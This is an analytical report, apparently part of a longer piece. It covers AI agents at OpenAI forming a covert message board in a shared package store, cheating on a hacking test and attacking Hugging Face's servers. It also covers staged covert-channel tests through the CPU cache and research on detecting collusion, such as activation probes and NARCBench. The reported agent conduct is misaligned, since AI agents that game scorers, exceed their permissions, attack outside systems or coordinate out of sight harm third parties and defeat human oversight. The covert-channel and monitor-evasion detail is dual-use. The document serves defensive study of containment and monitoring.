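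By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information from the board. In late June, agents took control of the store while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They used the board to share commands and results. Their activity overloaded the store, which stopped working late on 4 July.

OpenAI took the store offline the next day. Over 5 and 6 July, it removed the shared login from new work, blocked the weaknesses it had found and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

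### The July board

Agents started a new board on 8 July. This time they wrote their messages in folder names instead of in files. According to OpenAI, these agents ran on an internal research model that had trained while the earlier board existed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) studies the July board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

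OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Within a few hours of the first message on the main July board, more than 50 of them had found the board and sent over 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. These figures exclude several smaller boards and everything agents wrote in May and June.

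Many of the agents that looked for help had impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness, but some of those weaknesses can't be exploited, and the test's developers can't always tell which ones in advance. On the first evening, agents mostly asked questions and requested help. Later they mostly shared information and ideas, usually about how to cheat on the test. Some agents with the same task formed teams, and a few of these teams tried to solve their task as intended.

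The largest projects tried to fool the scorer, the program that marks the test. Agents assumed that it would check how they had obtained an answer as well as whether the answer was right. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so hundreds of agents spent much of their time trying to get around something that apparently didn't exist. Because the agents shared their conclusions, mistakes could spread among them as easily as discoveries.

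The agents also divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents adopted words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with each other's work, but disputes still broke out. Wijk and colleagues also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Some recruited others, looking for agents with little of their budget left and pressing them to take part.

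Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. An agent that ran an experiment learned something the others could not have worked out for themselves, and it could use the board to tell them.

On 11 July, most of the activity shifted to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents hoped to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, running commands on Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private code repositories. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the shared project and were generally inclined to help their peers. Activity fell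 sharply over the next two days, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended.

### The warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble four times before they shut the board down:

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the board, and agents on the internet without permission | Agents kept using the board |
| 27 June | An alert about a network scan, which staff traced to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board | Staff let the test continue |
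| 5 July | An alert after the store failed, then evidence that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the store offline and restricted access |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity connected with the store | Staff stopped the test and disabled the board on 20 July |

The board lasted nearly ten weeks after the first note, including about eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw an agent using it. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

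OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or the significance of agents communicating with each other. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Staff may have missed the significance partly because each alert looked like a familiar security problem. A network scan, a server failure and unusual account activity set off the three alerts, and the notes set off none. The scan may not even have looked very strange during a test of hacking ability. In July, responders treated the store much as they would have treated any server after a break-in. They removed the intruders' access and blocked the weaknesses the intruders had used, but the agents still had a shared place to write.

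Staff may also have seen the messages as harmless. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work together, and it argues in its technical report that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, although it can create risks. An agent that asks for a missing file doesn't look dangerous. The board became dangerous because it let hundreds of agents build on each other's findings, which was hard to see from a single note.

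After the discovery on 20 July, OpenAI removed the package store from this research environment. It also required agents there to run in micro virtual machines, which are small and start quickly, and initially blocked all their outgoing network traffic. OpenAI later said it had also paused research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code.

### An ordinary storage channel

The package store met all four of Kemmerer's conditions for a storage channel. All the agents could reach it because they shared one copy, and Wijk and colleagues understood that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep different users' activity separate.

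The agents could also change the store's contents by making requests, because the store cached what they requested. In July, an agent could therefore post a message with only the permissions it needed to install packages. An operator might wrongly assume that an agent with such limited permissions can only read from the store.

Agents could also see which packages other agents had fetched, and some noticed this before anyone had posted on the July board. At that stage the store was a side channel, because the agents being observed were only installing software. It became a covert channel once agents began writing to it for other agents to read.

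The fourth condition, starting to communicate and staying synchronized, was easy to meet because agents could read stored notes later. The agent that later handed out many assignments arrived about ten hours after the board began and could still catch up.

The channel was also fast enough for any message the agents wanted to send. One request on the July board was more than 200 characters long. A 128-bit key takes 32 characters in hexadecimal, so a message of that length could hold six keys.

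OpenAI could have closed the channel earlier by giving each agent its own package cache, though this would have meant storing many packages several times. It could also have kept the shared store and monitored it. Auditing would have worked better here than for most covert channels, because anyone with access who listed the store's folders could have read the messages. Lampson worried about leaks that leave no evidence, but this one left investigators more than 70,000 messages and files. The main failure was that nobody routinely monitored the store, and the people who came across the board had no rule requiring them to treat unsanctioned communication as an incident in its own right.

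That last point is an inference from what the responders did on 27 June, when they knew about the board and let the test continue. OpenAI's technical report does not describe the rules the responders were following.

### The containment tests

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes new defences and the company's attempts to break through them. In an earlier incident, on 20 September, an agent on a web-search task got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. *Изолированные ИИ научились переговариваться через кеш CPU. OpenAI раскрыла опасный эксперимент* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after about 12 minutes and an employee confirmed it three minutes later. The run didn't stop automatically, and staff ended it by hand about two and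 a half hours after the confirmation. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools for 11 days.

The agent in September contacted an outside service to get around the restriction without being told to, but it did not contact another isolated instance. By contrast, OpenAI staged the communication tests and told the agents what to attempt.

For these tests, OpenAI had its strongest models attack specially prepared copies of its infrastructure, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The researchers gave the agents source code, configuration files and technical documents. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before an attacker does, but Antipov points out that it means the discoveries were not entirely the agents' own work. Some agents tried to escape from their virtual machines and others tried to reach the internet. In a third set of tests,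 the researchers tested whether agents working on isolated tasks could communicate.

In the best-known communication test, two agents ran in separate micro virtual machines on one physical computer. They had no network connection to each other and no shared file they could write to. Researchers gave them invented secrets to exchange, and the agents passed these through the processor cache.

机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists three other resources that agents used in the tests:

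- shared storage
- competition for processor time
- a cache of TLS certificates, which websites use to prove their identity

The certificate cache belonged to the system that gives agents offline access to web pages. All four resources were outside the virtual machines. People had already built channels through caches and disks, and OpenAI's tests showed that AI agents can carry out this kind of attack themselves.

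Some agents worked out more for themselves than others. In most of the tests, researchers either told the agents which channel to use or gave them a protocol for sending and reading the messages. An agent with a ready-made protocol mainly has to write working code and cope with noise. That still takes skill, but the agent doesn't have to find a shared resource or choose a convention.

In one test, researchers gave the agents only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents used it to build a channel, agree on an encoding and exchange information. This is stronger evidence of capability than a test that gives agents more guidance, although the list still narrowed the search and each agent had been given the same goal. It is unclear from the article in 机器之心 whether the agents agreed on the encoding before the test separated them or settled on it independently.

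Most of the channels were slow and hard to use. The article gives no data rates or error rates, so readers cannot compare the agents' cache channel with those that people have built. A slow channel may still be fast enough to send a short secret, as the successful exchanges show. As with any such measurement, the results are only a lower bound on what the channels can carry.

### What OpenAI changed

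Before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and strengthened the mechanisms for stopping a run in an emergency. It decided not to train the model involved in the September incident any further. Its frontier models now do reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, in an offline environment. They can search and browse a large stored collection of web pages there, but they can't reach the live internet.

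虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026) describes the new arrangement as layered defences, in which containers, micro virtual machines and limits on access to cloud services back up the offline web. OpenAI also helped fix the open-source software in which its agents had found weaknesses. According to 机器之心, OpenAI now includes large-scale attacks by its own models in the safety case it must make before starting future frontier training.

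These changes protect the outside world and OpenAI's own servers better than they separate agents from one another. Many agents share the offline web, and its certificate cache served as a channel between them. The package store, which OpenAI set up partly to reduce agents' direct contact with the internet, had a similar history. An operator that replaces an outside service with an internal one for all its agents should check whether one agent's requests can change what another sees. If they can, the new service may connect agents that previously shared nothing.

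An operator could give each agent its own copy of such a service, or fix the contents in advance so that requests change nothing. With fixed contents, agents that compete for the same server might still have a timing channel. The changes that 机器之心 describes include neither separate machines nor a divided processor cache, so agents on the same computer may still be able to communicate through the cache.

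### Capability and inclination

The message board is good evidence that agents will sometimes communicate against their operator's intentions without being asked. Several circumstances made this more likely. OpenAI had trained the internal research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and the tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The model had also trained while the first board existed, so it may have been rewarded for looking for one. Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests joined the board.

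These circumstances don't explain everything. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, took part in the July board too, although in a version with fewer safeguards. The agent that asked for a protein file on 12 May was in an ordinary training run, with no hacking task and no existing board to copy. It was missing a file, had somewhere to write, and had reason to think another agent might read what it wrote. Many agents doing routine work will at some point be in the same position.

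The board is weaker evidence that agents want to communicate secretly. The agents left readable messages where OpenAI's staff could inspect them, and gave their reasons in transcripts that investigators later read. An agent that wanted above all to avoid human attention would probably have been more careful.

The October tests show that agents can use timing channels, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would choose to, because researchers told them to communicate. Even together, the two cases don't show that agents will use timing channels whenever they want to talk. Use of the board spread because notes stay where they are, so an agent could find one by accident and reply hours later. A timing signal lasts only as long as the sender keeps producing it, and the receiver has to be measuring the right resource at that moment. In the tests, researchers removed much of this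 difficulty by giving both agents the same task and, usually, the same channel.

The agents' behaviour in July also suggests that they prefer easier routes. After OpenAI restricted the package store, they found another way to write to it, which was much simpler than signalling through hardware. This preference offers some reassurance while easy routes remain, but less once an operator has closed them. Agents on the board worked for days on difficult projects, so difficulty alone might not deter them.

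An agent's ability to use a covert channel can also matter when it has no inclination to do so, because someone else may instruct it to. *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, from Tom's Hardware, gives the example of a hijacked agent on a shared cloud server, which could in theory pass data to another agent on the same machine without being detected by a monitor that watched only the network. For an operator worried about that attack, a test that instructs agents to communicate covertly is quite realistic.

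None of these accounts reports an agent using a timing channel without being asked. The timing channels that Antipov and 机器之心 describe all came from OpenAI's tests, while the agents on the message board communicated in writing. This is only weak evidence that no agent has ever used one unasked, because a timing signal leaves no written record and Wijk and colleagues say that their data missed a small fraction of the agents' communication. But they did have the agents' written reasoning, and agents that discussed their cheating so openly would probably have mentioned a plan to signal through the processor.

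## Monitoring, and oversight that relies on separate AI instances

Operators who can't close every covert channel can monitor agents for signs that they are using one. Monitors can examine the timing of shared resources, records of what agents did, or the calculations inside the models. But covert signals may be so rare that most alarms are false, and a monitor that is an AI instance may coordinate with the agents it watches.

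### Patterns in timing and hardware use

Early detectors for timing channels looked for unusual patterns in the gaps between network packets. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields (2004), in *IP Covert Timing Channels*, tested for regularity by dividing traffic into windows and comparing how widely the gaps varied within each one. In ordinary traffic, this variation changes from window to window as people start and stop what they are doing. A program that keeps signalling in the same way produces similar variation in every window, but so does an innocent program that checks for updates at fixed intervals, which makes false alarms likely.

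Gianvecchio and Wang (2007), in *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, instead measured the entropy of the gaps, which changes if a sender uses an unusual mix of gap lengths. They also measured conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next gap given the previous ones. Suppose half the gaps are short and half are long. Their entropy is one bit in any order, but if short and long gaps strictly alternate, the conditional entropy is zero. Measuring both can therefore reveal an unusual order even when the mix looks normal. Gianvecchio and Wang added a correction for small samples, in which most long sequences of gaps occur only once, making the next gap look more predictable than it is.

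Both tests need examples of ordinary traffic for comparison. These may be hard to get for AI agents because their workload changes with every new task and model.

Network tests also miss signals that stay inside one computer, such as those in the processor cache in OpenAI's October tests. An operator can look for these by watching the processor's built-in counters for unusual cache activity, as Wu and colleagues suggested. An ordinary search of a large database can look much like two programs signalling through the cache, so an unusual count proves little on its own. The operator should also keep the counters away from the agents, since Zhang and colleagues used similar counters on GPUs to spy on a neighbouring machine.

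### Logs and comparisons between instances

Storage channels are easier to monitor because stored values can stay in place for days. A useful log of a package store would record which agent caused each entry and which agents later read it. Any entry that passed between two isolated agents is a possible message. Most such entries would be ordinary software, so a monitor could ignore those that exactly match a published package and flag the rest. This would catch notes written into an entry, but it would miss a signal that an agent sent by choosing which published packages to fetch.

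A log is useful only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI was slow to act on the message board. The cryptographer Green (2026) adds in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt the store in July, it left in place an operating system weakness that had been public for weeks.

An operator can also test for channels directly by giving one instance a random value and checking whether the value affects any other instance. If the value is one of about a million equally likely numbers, another instance that produces it has almost certainly received it. The operator doesn't need to know which channel carried it. But the test finds nothing if the instances have no reason to pass on that value, or if the receiver never shows any sign of having it.

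Looking for instances that merely behave alike is much less informative, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. A group of *n* instances has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 instances have 499,500. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs would produce about 5,000 false alarms.

### Detecting collusion from a model's internals

A monitor's access to data often matters more than its method of analysis. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that monitors looking for signals hidden in images scored 0.61 when they saw only the pixels and 1.00 when they also had a reference for comparison. Guessing would score 0.5.

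A language model's developer can read its activations, the intermediate numbers the model calculates as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers. If collusion leaves such a pattern, a probe might detect it whichever channel the agents use.

A team led from the University of Oxford tested this idea on groups of agents. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, built a test set called NARCBench, which has three parts:

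| Part | Scenarios | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 50 committee discussions in 17 fields | Training the probes |
| Transfer | Six other kinds of task, including code review and news writing | Testing |
| Stego | Blackjack games with secret signals between players | Testing |

In the blackjack games, one agent counts cards and tells a teammate when the remaining deck favours the player. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* explains that the two agents invent a code before each game and use it in ordinary table talk.

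Each agent's probe produces a score, and the detector has to combine the scores without knowing which agents, if any, are colluding. Let *x* be the full set of scores. For a known group *G*, the detector can calculate the likelihood ratio

Λ(*G*) = p(*x* if *G* colludes) / p(*x* if nobody colludes)

and raise an alarm if it is above some threshold. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same rate of false alarms catches more collusion by that group. When the group is unknown, the detector can take the largest ratio over all possible groups, or an average. With *n* agents there are 2^*n* − *n* − 1 groups of two or more, which is 26 groups for five agents and over a million for 20. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every possible group, and none of the methods they tried was best on every task.

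The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding episode gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. On the blackjack games, the best method for each of four openly available models scored between 0.99 and 1.00, although the probes had been trained only on committee discussions. An operator would have to choose a method before seeing the results, so they might get somewhat lower scores.

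Language models that read only the table talk were bad at detecting collusion. When told to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion, including the honest ones. In another test, a Claude Sonnet model that had seen examples of the probes' training data caught 11 of 20 games with collusion.

The probes were less reliable on the Transfer tasks. They also generalized only partly to other researchers' tests, in which agents colluded without being told to. A detector has to work in such cases if it is supposed to catch agents that coordinate on their own, as OpenAI's agents did on the message board. Text monitors would struggle with these cases too. In one of the tests, agents mentioned the coordination in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

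### Instructions and decisions

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) offer an explanation for the partial transfer. In NARCBench, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could perform well just by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents who received the same instruction and refused it. A probe that detects the decision to collude should give these agents low scores.

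| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NARCBench's type of probe, colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Best probe trained on refusers too, instruction present | 1.00 |
| The same probe, instruction removed | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices, instruction removed | 0.73 |
| Agents whose training gave them a goal of colluding, no instruction | 0.995 |

NARCBench's type of probe therefore did no better than chance at distinguishing colluders from refusers. The results for free choices are more encouraging because all those agents had received the same instruction, so the probe must have detected something about the decision. The last result suggests that probes can also detect a shared goal that no prompt mentions, although they may have detected some other effect of the special training.

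NARCBench scored the committee discussions after they had ended in a vote. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. To prevent harm, an operator needs to detect collusion before the vote.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest episodes, the free-choice probe caught 45% of attempts before the vote. That is weak for a security system but much better than the 5% caught by the best text-based monitor that Mohsin and Rahman could build. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote.

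Probes also need access to activations. Developers have that access for their own models, and so does anyone running an open-weight model, but a company that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't.

### Rare signals and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few sessions contain a signal. Let *p* be the share of sessions with a signal, *s* the share of signals the detector catches (its sensitivity), and *f* the share of innocent sessions it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

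*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a signal, and a detector has 99% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate. In a million sessions, 100 contain a signal, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 sessions without a signal, so only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

This table shows the share of correct alarms at other rates, still with 99% sensitivity:

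| Sessions with a signal | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving sensitivity. In the example, perfect sensitivity would add one correct alarm, while lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 wrong ones. But low rates are hard to measure. Mohsin and Rahman point out that NARCBench's Transfer part has at most a few dozen honest episodes. With 50 episodes, one false alarm gives a rate of 2%. They also found that a threshold set for one style of prompt no longer guaranteed its false alarm rate when the wording changed.

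Nobody knows how common covert signals between AI agents are, and the rate probably varies a great deal between settings. In July 2026, Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 1% of the tens of thousands in the tests. If the detector in the example had worked equally well there, at least half of its alarms would have been correct. Signals are also likely to occur in clusters, because each one has a sender and a receiver. An investigator who confirms one alarm therefore has good reason to check every agent that shared a resource with the flagged agent.

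A second detector can filter out many false alarms. If another detector with the same accuracy checked the 10,098 alarms, and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would keep 98 correct alarms and about 100 false ones.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's multi-stage monitoring system. Classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The system is designed to detect unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, so its use doesn't show how well it would detect a timing signal.

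Adding monitoring stages helps only if their errors differ. If two detectors both react to the word "collusion" in an agent's instructions, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

### When instances check one another

Operators can have one instance review another's work, or give the same task to several instances and compare their answers. Both methods depend on the instances being unable to coordinate. A reviewer that has agreed to overlook a flaw provides no protection, and matching answers are weak evidence if the instances agreed on them beforehand. Security Affairs' *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* describes the July incident as breaking the assumption that each agent would remain fully contained.

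Schemes with several reviewers usually also count on them to fail independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three reviewers all miss a particular flaw is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. If the three can coordinate, they can let any flaw through.

Copies of one model may fail together without coordinating. Suppose their shared training makes every copy miss the same 5% of flaws, and each copy independently misses about 5.3% of the others. A single reviewer still misses 10% overall, so a test of one reviewer would show no difference. But three reviewers together now miss

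0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%, which is 50 times the figure for independent reviewers. Adding more copies can't bring it below 5%.

Closing channels won't stop copies of a model from missing the same flaws, or from each deciding alone to let the same work pass. An operator can estimate this risk by planting known flaws and counting how often reviewers miss the same ones. This measures shared mistakes better than shared intentions, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Human reviewers, or models from a different developer, would probably share fewer blind spots.

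When instances do need to communicate, they may need to send very little information. A reviewer already has the work, so one bit is enough to tell it whether to approve. The work itself can carry that bit, so running the reviewer on separate hardware can't isolate it from the instance it reviews.

Monitors that check instances one at a time can also miss harm that appears only when the instances' actions are combined. Mohsin and Rahman cite work by Makins and colleagues (2026) in which such monitors missed an attack divided among several instances unless the defender knew which instances belonged together.

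### What a cap can secure

A channel capped at 0.1 bits per second carries at most 8,640 bits a day, or about one kilobyte. The cap effectively prevents an agent from leaking a large database, but by Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion, it may do nothing to stop the agent from leaking a yes-or-no answer.

Caps also add up. An operator with 1,000 independent channels, each capped at 0.1 bits per second, has a combined limit of

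1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits per second.

That is about a megabyte a day, and it reaches the Orange Book's boundary for a "high" rate, even though developers could have ignored each channel on its own. To keep the total at 0.1 bits per second, the operator would have to cap each channel at 0.0001 bits per second, or one bit every 2 hours and 47 minutes. The total matters most if all the information reaches one receiver, or if the receivers can pool what they learn.

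Adding up separate measurements can underestimate the total capacity when the same noise affects two channels. In Millen's example, Ben learns nothing about Ann from a light that a stranger also flips at random. But if there are two lights, and the stranger always flips both together while Ann can flip only one, Ben can tell what Ann did by checking whether the lights match. The pair carries one bit per look, even though each light alone has zero capacity. An operator therefore needs to measure channels together if the same background activity disturbs them.

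Schroeder de Witt's strategic confinement argument concerns the step from a small capacity to a small harm. Suppose an agent knows 1,000 yes-or-no facts about a customer. One would cause $100,000 of damage if it leaked, and each of the others would cause $10. The table compares an agent that leaks facts at random with one that chooses the most harmful:

| Facts leaked | Average damage, random choice | Damage, strategic choice |
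|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,100 | $100,090 |
| 1 | $110 | $100,000 |

Lowering the cap from ten bits to one reduces the damage tenfold if the leak is random, but hardly at all if the agent is strategic.

The example assumes that the receiver knows which fact the bit refers to. Otherwise the sender needs about ten more bits to identify one fact out of 1,000, and a one-bit cap would prevent the leak. Copies of the same model may not need these extra bits if they would both pick the same fact as the most damaging. A cap is much more useful if copies rarely agree, and how often they do has to be measured.

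One reply to Schroeder de Witt is that caps still make covert communication slower, costlier and easier to detect. A sender has to keep using the shared resource for longer, which takes time and computing power away from its task, and the information may be out of date by the time it arrives. A longer transmission also gives monitors more chances to notice it. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of detecting a signal in each minute of transmission. The chance of detecting a message that takes *t* minutes is then 1 − 0.99^*t*:

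| Message | 1 bit per second | 0.1 bits per second | 0.002 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0.02% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 128-bit key | 2% | 19% | Over 99.9% |

This reply is convincing for long messages, because with the lowest cap a sender would almost certainly be caught before it finished sending a key. The reply is much weaker for the single bit in Schroeder de Witt's argument, which would usually escape detection even with that cap. Caps and monitoring therefore work well together against large leaks, but a scheme that one bit could defeat needs some other protection.

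The benefit also depends on how fast the operator responds. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI aims to warn staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting a problem. Staff who can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes should pause the activity. In that hour, a channel could carry 360 bits at 0.1 bits per second, or nearly three 128-bit keys, but only about seven bits at 0.002 bits per second.

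### Isolation in safety documents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes AI systems hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

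If such a case relied on one instance to check another, it would need evidence about how much the two could communicate and how often both would fail together even without communicating. A successful test of the sandbox's outer boundary doesn't provide evidence about either.

OpenAI's August 2026 statement on pacing model development requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. Network controls are supposed to prevent a single break-in from giving an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced systems' permanent permissions.

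Removing a shared service can close a channel between agents, but OpenAI presents such measures mainly as protection against break-ins. Its statement sets no limit on communication between agents and gives no channel capacities. In its October tests, OpenAI treated communication between isolated tasks as a failure in its own right. This change is important because two agents can signal to each other without either one escaping its environment.

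OpenAI also widened its monitoring in the August statement. It had previously concentrated on its own staff's use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This includes evaluations like those in which agents built the July message board.

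OpenAI's November statement on managing frontier risk added faster ways to stop a run. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, a channel of 100 bits per second could carry 3,500 bits, and one of 0.1 bits per second could carry three or four. Two agents communicating through a processor cache would not set off the automatic stop, because they never reach the internet. Someone would have to notice them by other means and order the halt.

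In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI supports this proposal with its own experience of models that got around controls meant to isolate them.

NIST's optional SC-31 control is more specific about covert channels. It requires estimates of their capacity, which would supply some of the evidence needed in a safety case for separate instances. These estimates would not cover copies that act alike because of their shared training, since no information passes between them.
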